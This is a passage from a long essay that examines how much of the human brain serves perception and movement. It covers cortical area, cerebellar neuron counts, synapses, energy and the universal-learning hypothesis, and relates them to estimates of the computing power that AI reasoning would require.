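Vision accounts for most of the difference between the two species, taking up 52% of the cortex in Van Essen's macaque data and 27% in his human data. The shares for touch and movement are only slightly smaller in humans, and the share for hearing is larger, at 8% compared with 3%. It would therefore be misleading to say that evolution moved the human brain away from the senses in general.

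Humans and macaques also differ more in the primary visual area than in visual cortex as a whole. The primary visual area's share of the cortex is about a sixth as large in humans as in macaques, while the share of all visual areas together is about half as large. Some of the areas that follow the primary and secondary visual areas are larger relative to those two in humans than in macaques. If we assumed that the share of all visual areas differed by the same factor as the primary area's, we would estimate that visual cortex makes up less than a tenth of human cortex.

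Among monkeys, too, the primary visual area tends to cover a smaller share of a larger cortex. Ikeda and colleagues used the same MRI methods on 20 marmosets, 9 night monkeys and 32 macaques. The area covered 20.4% of the cortex in the marmosets, which had the smallest cortex of the three. It covered 18.8% in the night monkeys and 11.7% in the macaques. Van Essen's figure for humans is lower still, at 2.2%, although he used a different method and only one hemisphere.

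Factors other than brain size also affect how much of the cortex is sensory. In night monkeys, which are active after dark and eat many insects, a group of areas that process visual motion covered 2.4% of the cortex, compared with 0.9% in macaques and 1.2% in marmosets. Their auditory cortex was also relatively large. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that these expansions help the animals in dim light, but caution that all of their night monkeys were older than any of the other animals, which might have affected the comparison. Still, if an animal's way of life can more than double the share of particular sensory areas, we cannot work out the human proportions from brain size alone.

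Hofman describes the hedgehog's neocortex as almost entirely sensory and motor. In the galago, a small primate, association cortex separates the sensory areas from one another and also appears in front of the motor cortex. Both regions of association cortex have expanded greatly in humans. The allocation claim is therefore almost literally true of hedgehogs but less accurate for primates, especially humans.

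Statements about primates in general can hide this difference. Sereno wrote in his 1996 notes that visual areas occupy over half of the primate neocortex. That is close to the macaque figure, but his group later found that the maps for vision, hearing and the body together cover slightly less than half of the human neocortex.

The choice of species affects the discount argument. If we took area as a rough guide to computation, basing an estimate for humans on macaque proportions would make a reasoning machine seem to need about half as much computation as it would under the human figures.

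### The dispute over prefrontal cortex

Much of the cortex outside the sensory and motor areas lies at the front of the brain, in the prefrontal cortex, whose size people have long linked to human intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether it is disproportionately large in humans. Gabi and colleagues argued in 2016 that it is not, because its share of the cortex's neurons is no larger in humans than in other primates. Donahue and colleagues argued in 2018 that it is, because it takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques.

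Both findings can be correct. Stepien and colleagues, who review both studies, conclude that the human frontal and prefrontal regions have expanded in volume, surface area and white matter. They report that researchers attribute the expansion to increased connectivity and not necessarily to more neurons. Neurons with longer branches and more connections take up more room, so a region can grow without gaining a larger share of the cells. Hofman gives some microscopic evidence for this. Cortical neurons are arranged in narrow columns, which in certain areas, especially the prefrontal cortex, are wider in humans than in other primates because the cell bodies have more space around them for fibres and synapses.

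"Disproportionately" also has two meanings here. It can mean that the prefrontal cortex takes up a larger share of the human brain than of a monkey's, or that the human share is larger than we would expect in a primate with a brain as big as ours. If the prefrontal share rises steadily with brain size across all primates, humans have the largest share but still fit the general pattern, and the prefrontal cortex is disproportionate only in the first sense.

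The answer also depends on which areas count as prefrontal. The prefrontal areas in the 1991 macaque map cover 9.4% of the neocortex, but the map classes area 46 as visual. Counting area 46 as prefrontal raises the figure by about a fifth, to 11.4%. If two studies classify such areas differently in monkeys and humans, they can give different estimates of prefrontal expansion even when their measurements are accurate.

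Settling this dispute would not change the sensory and motor share by much, because the human estimates of 47% and 49% do not depend on how the prefrontal cortex compares with a monkey's. The dispute matters more for the second part of the allocation claim, that little tissue serves abstract thought. Large parts of the parietal and temporal lobes also lie outside the sensory and motor areas, though people who make the claim sometimes treat the prefrontal cortex as the seat of thought and everything behind it as serving perception and movement. Those parts would still need to be explained even if the human prefrontal cortex were exactly as large as expected for a primate of our size.

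## Counting neurons instead of area: the cerebellum and the choice of unit

About half of the human cortex, by surface area, is sensory and motor tissue. The cortex matters much less if we count neurons, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. If the cerebellum serves movement, then so do most of the brain's neurons, regardless of what the cortex does.

### How researchers counted the neurons

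Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports that she and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists about this figure in 2007. Most believed that someone had established the number, but none could name the original source.

Neurons are hard to count because their density varies so much from place to place that a small sample can mislead. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got around this by breaking a piece of preserved brain down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely and mix evenly, so that a few drops represent the whole piece. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei gives the number of cells. A dye that binds to DNA makes all the nuclei visible under a microscope, and an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron, shows what fraction belong to neurons.

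Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and others applied this method in 2009 to the brains of four men who died between the ages of 50 and 71. The brains had an average of 86 billion neurons, with 69 billion in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cortex and about 1 billion everywhere else. The cerebellum made up 10% of their brain mass.

The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) objected in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that four brains are too few to support so exact a figure. The standard deviation was 8.1 billion, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion. The true average for men could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Goriely found only one other count of the whole brain by the same method, by Lent's group, of five women aged 71 to 84. It averaged 67 billion, and he could find no clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025) defended the original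 figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.

The allocation claim depends on the cerebellum's share of the neurons, which is more certain than the total. Herculano-Houzel cites separate counts by other groups that found 21 to 26 billion neurons in the cortex and 101 billion in the cerebellum. Those counts are much higher than hers, but they also put about 80% of the neurons in the cerebellum. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports a similar share in five species of hoofed mammals, where the cerebellum has 82% of the brain's neurons in 11% of its mass.

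### From neurons to movement

In a forum post, *Correcting a misconception*, a medical student draws the usual conclusion that the cerebellum's neurons can plausibly be approximated as a filter on the noisy signals travelling from the rest of the brain to the limbs. On this view, the allocation claim is true by a wide margin when we count neurons.

For that reading to be true, only about half of the cerebellum's neurons have to serve the senses or movement. Half of the brain's 86 billion neurons is 43 billion. If half of the cortex's neurons serve the senses and movement, in line with its division by area, and all the neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum do too, together they contribute about 9 billion. The cerebellum must supply the other 34 billion, which is almost exactly half of its neurons.

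### What the cerebellum is connected to

In *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2011), Buckner, Krienen and colleagues looked for the cortical areas linked to each part of the cerebellum. The cortex and cerebellum communicate through chains of several neurons, which researchers cannot trace in living people, so the team used fMRI scans of 1,000 healthy young adults at rest. They assigned each point in the cerebellum to the cortical network whose activity rose and fell most closely with its own, using the networks that Yeo and colleagues had defined that year.

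Most of the cerebellum is coupled to association cortex, according to *Cerebellar Parcellation Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, the FreeSurfer summary published with the maps. Each network's share of the cerebellum was generally proportional to its extent in the cerebral cortex, with a few exceptions such as the primary visual area. A later review, *Cerebellar Contributions to Major Depression*, interprets the same results as linking about half of the cerebellar cortex to higher cognitive and emotional functions. It also notes that the tissue looks the same under the microscope throughout the cerebellum, so a region's share of the volume is probably a fair guide to its share of the neurons.

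These results put the sensory and motor share of the cerebellum at about half or somewhat less, very close to the level the claim requires. As in the cortex, the share depends on which areas we count as sensory. If we count the frontal eye fields and similar areas in Yeo's attention networks, we should also count their partners in the cerebellum. If the cerebellum has roughly the same proportions as the cortex, counting neurons instead of area gives another near tie, not a large majority for movement.

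Coupling at rest does not show what the cerebellum does with the signals. Its fMRI signal reflects mainly the activity of incoming fibres, so a correlation with prefrontal cortex could arise simply because the cerebellum receives plans and turns them into movements. Tracing in monkeys makes this less likely. Kelly and Strick used viruses that pass from neuron to neuron, and reported in 2003 that a prefrontal area sends signals to one part of the cerebellum and receives them back from the same part. The primary motor area has a separate loop.

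King and colleagues tested the cerebellum more directly in 2019. They scanned 24 people who performed 26 tasks, including finger movements, mental arithmetic, language and memory tasks, and watching films. Different tasks activated different parts of the cerebellum, and large parts responded to tasks that needed little movement. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein had objected to earlier imaging work, arguing that thinking tasks often involve unnoticed eye movements, which the cerebellum helps to control. King and colleagues accounted for eye movements and button presses in their analysis and still found regions that responded to language and memory tasks. Those regions are active during thought, but the study doesn't show whether thought needs them.

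The size of the human cerebellum also gives some support to the idea that it plays a role in thought. Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020), in *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area*, scanned a preserved human cerebellum for 12 hours, finely enough to follow its smallest folds. When they flattened its surface by computer, it formed a strip almost a metre long and about 10 centimetres wide. The surface area was 1,590 square centimetres, or 78% of a typical area for the human neocortex. In a macaque the figure was 33%. The human cerebellum had nearly 18 times the surface area of the macaque's, while the human neocortex had between seven and eight times the area of the macaque's.

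They take this to mean that the cerebellum may have been as important as the neocortex for language, toolmaking and complex social life. They point out that in the parts of the cerebellum that receive touch, small patches representing distant parts of the body lie next to each other, which could help coordinate the whole body. Similar patches elsewhere might help people rearrange a plan or even an equation. This is a guess, since nobody has yet found such patches in the parts linked to thought. Toolmaking and speech also require precise movement, so the growth of the cerebellum is not by itself evidence that thought mattered more than movement.

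### Life with a damaged cerebellum, or none

Studies of people with cerebellar damage can test whether thought depends on this part of the brain. In 1998, Schmahmann and Sherman described 20 patients whose disease was confined to the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, switching between tasks, abstract reasoning, finding words and judging spatial relations, and some lost normal intonation or made grammatical errors. The problems were worst after damage to the posterior lobe, the part most closely coupled to association cortex. Damage to the anterior lobe, which contains a map of the body, had only minor effects on thinking. Habas (2021), in *Functional Connectivity of the Cognitive Cerebellum*, holds that tracing, patient and imaging studies together have firmly established that the cerebellum plays a major role in cognition and emotion.

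The most obvious effects of cerebellar damage are nevertheless on movement. Patients walk with their feet wide apart, overshoot when they reach for a cup, and slur their words. Their movements lose timing and accuracy, but they are not paralysed, because the cortex can still activate the muscles. The effects on thinking are usually milder, and doctors overlooked them for much of the twentieth century.

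A few people are born without a cerebellum. Yu and colleagues reported in 2014 on a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Doctors found that she had no cerebellum. She did not walk unaided until she was seven, and other people could not understand her speech until she was about six. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her speech slightly and had a mild intellectual impairment. She was married and had a daughter.

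Her brain presumably lacked most of the usual number of neurons, tens of billions of them, yet she could move, speak and reason. Her case shows that the number of neurons in a structure is a poor guide to how much a person loses without it. It does not show that the cerebellum does nothing in other people, because other parts of her brain had her whole childhood to take over some of its work. She had some difficulty with both movement and thought, so her case also gives no reason to think that the neurons of the cerebellum serve only movement.

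### The elephant

Elephants fit the motor view of the cerebellum better than people do. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. The cerebellum held 251 billion of these, or 97.5%, leaving only about 6 billion for the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has 16 billion. The researchers suggest that the number of neurons in the elephant's cerebellum may be related to special sensory and motor abilities. Controlling the trunk is an obvious candidate for such an ability, since the trunk has no bones or joints and can bend anywhere along its length.

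If that is right, a cerebellum can use a huge number of neurons for sensing and moving, but this doesn't show that people use theirs in the same proportions. Because the tissue is so uniform, many researchers suspect that the cerebellum performs much the same operation on whatever signals it receives. An elephant's cerebellum might receive mostly signals about the trunk, while a person's receives many from association cortex. Nobody has mapped the elephant's networks in a scanner, so this explanation remains untested.

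It is also difficult to treat a neuron as a fixed amount of thought or computing. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but few people would say it reasons three times as well. Herculano-Houzel thinks that neurons in the relevant cortical areas, and in the cerebellar circuits that work with them, matter most for cognition. If so, we can learn little from the total for a whole brain until we know where the neurons are.

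### How densely neurons fill the cortex

Within the cortex, the senses have a larger share of the neurons than of the surface area. For *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues cut the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman into 101 slices from front to back and counted the neurons in each. They found around 20,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface at the very front and over 90,000 in parts of the primary visual area. The frontmost region had 10% of the grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, but only 7.6% of the neurons. The rear region had 23% of the grey matter and 33% of the neurons.

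The regions in this study were groups of slices and do not correspond exactly to functions. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the boundary of the rear region after they saw that its slices had unusually many neurons for their volume, so the figure for that region is not a count for visual cortex. We can roughly estimate the primary visual area's share of neurons from the hemisphere's average of about 49,000 neurons per square millimetre. If the area covers 2.2% of the cortex, as Van Essen measured, and has 90,000 neurons per square millimetre, it contains about 4% of the cortex's neurons, which is still a small share but nearly double its share of the surface.

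A complete count of cortical neurons by function exists for mice. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, divided the cortex of four mice into 18 areas. Sensory and motor areas together accounted for 61% of the surface, 70% of the volume and 72% of the neurons. Visual areas alone accounted for 12% of the surface, 11% of the volume and 17% of the neurons. Sensory and motor areas are a majority of the mouse cortex by all three measures, but in humans the choice of unit could determine whether they are a majority.

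Where cortical neurons are densely packed, they are smaller on average, including their branches. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos point out that small neurons suit the visual areas, which do much of their processing locally, while neurons at the front of the cortex have to combine information from across it. A neuron at the front may therefore have many more connections than one in the primary visual area. Counting the two as equal probably overstates how much of the cortex's computation is visual.

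### Synapses

The difference in connections is far greater in the cerebellum. Nearly all of its neurons are granule cells, which are among the smallest in the brain. A granule cell typically has about four short branches, each receiving input from a single fibre, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. Erdil uses a round figure of a thousand synapses per neuron for the whole brain, which is too high for granule cells and too low for cortical neurons.

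The granule cells pass their signals to much larger neurons called Purkinje cells, each of which receives about 200,000 synapses. Estimates of the number of Purkinje cells in a human brain range from about 15 to 30 million, which gives 3 to 6 trillion of these synapses. Synapses onto the granule cells add only about 0.3 trillion. Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the human neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses. On these figures, the cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons but only 2 to 4% of the synapses in the two structures combined. The count of 200,000 comes from rats, and human Purkinje cells may have several times as many. But even five times as many would leave the cerebellum with at most about a sixth of the total.

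If synapses are the right unit, the share of the brain that serves perception and movement again depends mostly on the cortex, and hardly on what the cerebellum is for. The number of synapses in the cortex probably follows its volume more closely than its number of neurons. The sensory and motor share of the cortex is smaller by volume than by surface area, so by synapses it might fall clearly below half. This is an inference from the structure of the cortex, because no one has counted synapses across the whole human cortex by function.

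### Energy

Unlike counts of neurons and synapses, energy use measures the brain's activity. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, although it is only about 2% of the body's mass. Much of this energy goes to signaling between neurons. If every gram of brain used energy at the same rate, the cerebellum would use about a tenth of the brain's energy, which matches its share of the brain's mass but is far below its share of the neurons.

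Jamadar and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, reviewed measurements of the brain's energy use and estimated that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during an effortful task than at rest. We can't infer from this that abstract thought accounts for a twentieth of the brain's work and that the rest goes to the senses and the body.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the comparison is with a resting brain, and people with nothing to do in a scanner still remember, plan and daydream. Perception also adds little to the brain's resting energy use. When Fox and colleagues showed people a visual pattern in 1988, the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose but only about 5% more oxygen, and the visual cortex is just one part of the brain. Most of the brain's energy supports activity that continues whether or not a person is looking at something or solving a problem.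 Subtracting the energy used at rest from the energy used during a task removes this activity, so we can't use the difference to work out how much of it serves thought and how much serves perception.

### What each unit could stand for in a computer

Each unit for measuring the brain has a rough counterpart in a computer or an artificial neural network, and the cerebellum's share of the brain varies greatly depending on the unit.

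| Unit | Cerebellum's approximate share | Rough counterpart in a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% of the brain | Simple processing units |
| Synapses | 2 to 4% of the cortex and cerebellum combined, perhaps up to a sixth | Stored numbers, or parameters |
| Surface area | 44% of the cortex and cerebellum combined | Area of the chips |
| Mass | 10% of the brain | Physical size of the machine |
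| Energy | 10% of the brain, if use per gram is uniform | Electricity used |

The number of synapses matters most for estimating how much a machine must store, because learning changes the strength of synapses. Estimating how many operations it must perform each second also requires knowing how often the synapses are active. Energy use is probably the closest available substitute for total synaptic activity, since signalling uses a lot of energy, but some energy also goes to maintaining the cells. A count of neurons is a weak guide to either storage or operations, because it gives a granule cell with four inputs the same weight as a Purkinje cell with 200,000.

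The discount argument depends on the share of the brain's operations that serves perception and movement. A forecaster who counted neurons and treated the whole cerebellum as motor could remove 80% of the brain from the estimate and conclude that a reasoning machine needs a fifth of the computing. If the forecaster counted synapses instead, leaving out the whole cerebellum would probably reduce the estimate by only a few per cent, and any larger reduction would have to come from the cortex.

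## Whether a piece of cortex has one job

The shares in the last two sections come from sorting tissue into categories and adding up each category. This works if each piece has one function. If the same square centimetre of cortex is involved in seeing, moving and deciding, the finding that 47% of the human cortex contains topological maps does not mean that 47% of its work is sensing and moving.

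### Movement signals across the mouse brain

The best evidence comes from mice, whose brains are small enough to record from many regions at once. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (2019), Musall, Kaufman and colleagues trained 11 mice to tell whether a series of flashes or clicks came from the left or the right. A mouse grabbed two handles to start a trial, saw or heard the series twice, waited a second, and licked a spout on the matching side for a drop of water. The mice carried a gene that makes active neurons glow, so a camera could film activity across the upper surface of the cortex through the skull. Other cameras and sensors tracked the mouse's body.

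The mice fidgeted throughout, whisking, moving their noses and flexing their hind legs, none of which the task required. Musall and colleagues used a statistical model to predict brain activity from these movements and from the events of the task. Fidgeting on its own accounted for 38% of the variation in activity, task events for 18%, and the movements the task required for 17%. These figures overlap, partly because mice tend to fidget at the same points in each trial. To find out what each group of variables added to the others, the researchers scrambled one group at a time and measured how much less of the variation the model explained. The drop was 18 percentage points for fidgeting and only 3 for task events.

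The result was similar for single neurons. Two neurons could have nearly the same average response over many trials, even though one followed the task and the other followed the mouse's fidgeting. A researcher who looked only at the averages could easily have labelled both as decision-making neurons.

In the same year, Stringer and colleagues reported in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* that movement signals reach even the visual cortex. They recorded more than 10,000 neurons there while mice ran on a floating ball, mostly in darkness. Facial movements predicted about a fifth of the variation in the neurons' activity. When the researchers showed the mice pictures, the movement signals continued alongside signals about the pictures.

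Many neurons carried both signals, but the two remained almost entirely separable. Suppose a whisker twitch raises one neuron's activity and lowers another's by the same amount, while a picture raises both equally. The sum of their activity then depends only on the picture, and the difference depends only on the twitch. Other parts of the brain could in principle read either signal from the same tissue by combining the activity of many more neurons in a similar way.

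The percentages in these results describe how the brain's activity varies from moment to moment, not total activity or the energy it uses. Movement predicts much of that variation, but this doesn't directly support the version of the allocation claim that concerns activity. Even with every variable included, Musall and colleagues' model left more than half of the variation unexplained. The mixture of vision and movement doesn't by itself change the total in the allocation claim, because the claim counts both together. The total would change only if tissue counted as sensory also did a good deal of thinking, or the reverse.

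Movement signals seem to be much weaker in the visual cortex of primates. For *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) filmed two macaques while recording 900 neurons or small clusters of neurons in their early visual areas. When the monkeys could look wherever they liked, their movements helped to predict the activity of 67% of these units. When they kept their eyes on a dot, so that the researchers knew what image fell on the retina, the figure dropped to 5%. Most of the apparent movement signal had come from changes in what the monkeys saw. In a preprint, *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2026) similarly report that responses linked to shifts of gaze largely disappeared without visual input.

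Neither study covered association cortex, but together they give good reason not to apply the mouse percentages to people. Talluri and colleagues also found that, in the one monkey they tested, paying attention to part of the scene changed activity about ten times as much as movement did. So early visual cortex in primates does carry a signal that some people would count as thought.

### What a signal shows about an area's function

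The largest survey of mixed signals comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on the same task and pool their recordings. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice from 12 laboratories. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. Sometimes the image was too faint to see well, or missing. For a stretch of trials, the image was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, so a mouse could also do better by remembering where recent images had appeared.

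Signals about the image were fairly limited. In the first tenth of a second, only 0.5% of neurons responded differently to images on the left and right, after the researchers accounted for the mouse's choice and other variables. The signal reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual area after about 42. Some regions in the midbrain and hindbrain followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. But signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain. The researchers could use activity in regions as different as the cerebellum, the hindbrain and the primary visual area to predict which way a mouse was about to turn the wheel.

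These signals may be less widespread than they appear. The mice chose correctly on 81% of trials, so the side of the image and the direction of the turn usually went together, and a region that carried only one of these signals would seem to carry both. Meshulam and colleagues note that their prediction method does not correct for this, so they also used tests that do.

Even a genuine signal does not prove that an area's function depends on it. Motor areas send copies of their commands to other regions, and moving muscles and skin send signals back to the brain. A region can therefore carry a movement signal without helping to produce the movement. It may also use the signal for something else. The visual cortex, for instance, might need a signal about head turns to distinguish them from motion in the scene.

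Researchers usually test whether an area is needed for a task by silencing it, and Musall and colleagues recommend this for areas that seem to take part in the task. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing regions with strong decision signals has sometimes had little effect on behaviour. This doesn't prove that those regions are normally unnecessary, because another region may take over. But it does mean that a map of where signals occur will usually exaggerate how many functions each area has.

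Not all apparent signs of thought turn out to be movement. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* found that, in a frontal region of the mouse brain, posture and movement could not fully explain signals about earlier trials.

### Planning in the motor strip

In people, even the primary motor area seems to do more than send commands to particular muscles. Textbooks show it as a continuous map of the body from foot to face. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, scanned seven adults at rest for 3 to 30 hours each to map each brain separately. They found three regions on each side that interrupt the map, alternating with the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. The same pattern appeared in averages from the largest existing collections of brain scans,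 which cover about 50,000 people.

The foot, hand and mouth areas are coupled mainly to the matching areas on the other side of the brain and to the neighbouring cortex for touch. The regions between them are coupled to one another and to a network that helps to start and control goal-directed actions. Gordon and colleagues also asked two of the participants to plan and then make hand and foot movements. The regions between the foot, hand and mouth areas were more active during planning than during movement, while those three areas were not. Two people is a small sample, but Sadiq and Waugh have since reported in a preprint, *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (2026), that the regions in between were 3.4 times as active at the cue for a movement as during it.

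Whether this counts as thought depends on the definition, but most people would probably still call planning how to coordinate a hand and a foot control of the body. Reclassifying these regions would also make little difference to the totals. All of the motor cortex covers about 7% of the human cortex by Van Essen's estimate, so reclassifying even half of it would lower the sensory and motor share by three to four percentage points. This would matter only because that share is already so close to half.

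### A gradual change from sensing to thinking

Areas of cortex may also differ by degree, which would make percentages harder to assign. In 2016, Daniel Margulies and colleagues used scans of 820 people at rest to look for the main pattern in how the cortex is connected. For each point on the cortex, they listed how closely its activity rose and fell with activity at every other point. An algorithm then arranged the points along lines, placing points with similar lists close together. The line that captured the most variation between points is called the principal gradient.

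The gradient runs from the primary sensory and motor areas to the default mode network, according to the summary in *Inferring neural signalling directionality from undirected structural connectomes*. The default mode network is a set of regions that tends to be active when people remember, daydream or think about other people. Margulies and colleagues found that its regions are also about as far as possible from the primary areas along the surface of the cortex. The review *Network hierarchy in Alzheimer's and Lewy body spectrum disorders* places the networks for attention and for controlling behaviour between the two ends.

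*Inferring neural signalling directionality* cuts this line at scores of −2 and 2, which gives three groups of regions: those tied to one sense or to movement, those that combine several, and a transitional group in the middle. A region's position on the line shows how similar its connections are to those of other regions, not how much of the time it serves perception. It therefore doesn't justify counting a region in the middle as half sensory to get a percentage without choosing cuts.

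The line also leaves out most of the differences between areas. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* used five such gradients, which together explained about 55% of the variation, so the first must explain less. The second gradient separates vision from bodily sensation and movement. *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* found the same two main axes in scans of 951 people, using a method that also tracks the order in which regions become active.

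A gradient does not rule out sharp borders. An algorithm that gives every point a score along a line will produce a range of scores even if the tissue changes abruptly in places, and the edge of the primary visual area is easy to see under a microscope. The broad order still seems real, and it is not unique to people. Buckner and Margulies (2019), in *Macroscale cortical organization and a default-like apex transmodal network*, found a similar sequence of networks leading outward from primary cortex in marmosets, using anatomical data instead of brain scans.

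### Rewired ferrets and people born blind

If experience decides what a piece of cortex does, then the percentage of the brain that serves perception and movement describes a typical adult with typical senses, not a fixed division. The best-known evidence that experience has this role comes from Mriganka Sur's group, which operated on newborn ferrets. The group destroyed some of the usual targets of the fibres from one eye and cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from the ears. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

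In 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that neurons in this rewired auditory cortex responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The neurons formed a map of these angles, but it was less orderly than a normal one. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested whether a few rewired ferrets could see with this cortex. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, using lights that the normal side of the brain could detect. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights. With the rewired pathway, they could also tell coarse stripes from a plain field, but they couldn't see stripes as fine as those they could see with the normal side of the brain.

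The human evidence concerns a larger change, from vision to language. In 2015, Lane and colleagues scanned 19 people who had been blind from birth and 18 sighted people. In the blind group, parts of the visual cortex were more active when people listened to sentences than when they remembered lists of made-up words or solved equations. Sentences with more complicated grammar increased the activity further, but harder equations did not. The sighted group did not show this pattern.

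There is some evidence that blind people need this activity. In 2004, Amedi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex briefly while volunteers thought of a verb to go with a noun. The pulses caused blind volunteers, but not sighted ones, to make more mistakes, usually by choosing a word with the wrong meaning. A woman blind from birth also lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged the visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal.

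In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to language, and other parts respond to sound and touch. If all of it switched to language, the share of their cortex that serves the senses would fall by about 27 percentage points, Van Essen's estimate for vision. The true change must be much smaller, because the parts that respond to sound and touch still serve the senses.

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023) that researchers have overinterpreted cases like these. They think that cortex never takes on a function unrelated to its original one, even early in life. In their view, an apparent new function comes from an old, weak input that became stronger when the main input disappeared. Maps don't show such inputs because researchers usually label each place with whatever activates it most. A place that responds strongly to sight and faintly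 to speech is labelled "visual", so if the person goes blind, it appears to have changed its job.

This seems plausible for blindness, since Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues reported in 2023 that speech slightly activates the primary visual area even in sighted people. It's harder to explain the ferrets this way, because surgery gave their auditory cortex an input it would never otherwise have had. But their auditory cortex exchanged one sense for another and did not start to plan or reason, and both senses require the brain to find patterns in signals from outside. The evidence therefore supports some flexibility between the senses, especially in newborn animals, but it is weaker evidence that sensory cortex can take over any kind of thought.

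### One learning procedure for the whole cortex

Some writers on AI draw a much stronger conclusion, that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same learning procedure and that areas differ mainly in what they learn from. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who was struck by how similar the cortex looks from place to place. As some of the evidence for this similarity, Sereno and colleagues report that most connections throughout the cortex reach less than a millimetre, and that the longer ones usually preserve the arrangement of neighbouring points.

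Jacob Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, contrasts this hypothesis with the view from evolutionary psychology that the mind consists of many specialised programs that evolved for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. Cannell thinks that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small set of simple circuits are innate. He argues that the genome has too little room to specify much more in a large brain, and that simple designs are easier for evolution to find. He cites the rewired ferrets and blind people whose visual cortex helps them find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The echolocation study he cites scanned only two such people.

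Cannell wrote this when artificial neural networks had recently started to do well at vision and speech, and he took their success as further support. If simple learning procedures can produce many different abilities in a machine, perhaps they do so in the brain. He also notes that many different learning algorithms, trained on suitable sensory data, develop features like those in the cortex, but he goes too far in calling this a computational proof. It shows that the data can shape the features, but it's poor evidence that the whole cortex uses one algorithm, because several different algorithms would produce the same features.

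Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, combines the hypothesis with a different division of the brain. He thinks that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (part of the basal ganglia) make up more than 90% of the brain's volume and learn from scratch, meaning that their output becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure that regulates hunger and other drives, work from birth and provide some of the signals that guide this learning. On this account, the sensory cortex and the prefrontal cortex belong in the same category, and the important division is between the parts that learn and the parts that guide their learning.

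Byrnes is mainly interested in what this would mean for controlling an AI built along similar lines. Such a system would learn its own concepts, so its designers would not know in advance where it would store the concept of curing a disease, for example. They would therefore find it hard to write code that made the system want to cure one. He thinks evolution faced the same problem, because the genome has no information about which neurons will come to represent a given idea.

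The hypothesis matters most to the remainder argument. If the cortex used a single procedure, there would be good reason to believe that the unmatched cortex is no harder to match than the rest, because engineers who had reproduced the procedure for vision could apply it to planning. They would still need the right data and feedback, which may be much harder to supply for long-range planning than for recognising cups.

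Several differences between areas count against the hypothesis. The fourth layer, where signals from the thalamus arrive in sensory areas, is thick and subdivided in the primary visual area but almost absent from the primary motor area. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the density of neurons varies more than fourfold between the front of the cortex and the primary visual area. Neurons also differ in shape and in how many connections they have. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings of a learning algorithm, such as the size of a network. He points out that the cortex changes gradually from six layers to three, which would be strange if six-layered and three-layered cortex ran unrelated algorithms. This is a fair point, but if any difference can count as a setting, it is hard to say what evidence would show that two areas run different algorithms.

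Some of the cortex's wiring also seems to be in place before an animal has seen anything. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even if researchers close the animal's eyelids before it can see. This preference isn't necessarily innate, because the cortex might learn it from waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open.

Learning from scratch also does not require a single learning algorithm. Byrnes says that the cortex could contain 50,000 very different ones and still learn from scratch, although he doubts that it has so many. Evidence that experience shapes every area would therefore not be enough to support the remainder argument, which depends on the areas learning in much the same way.

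## What abstract thought uses

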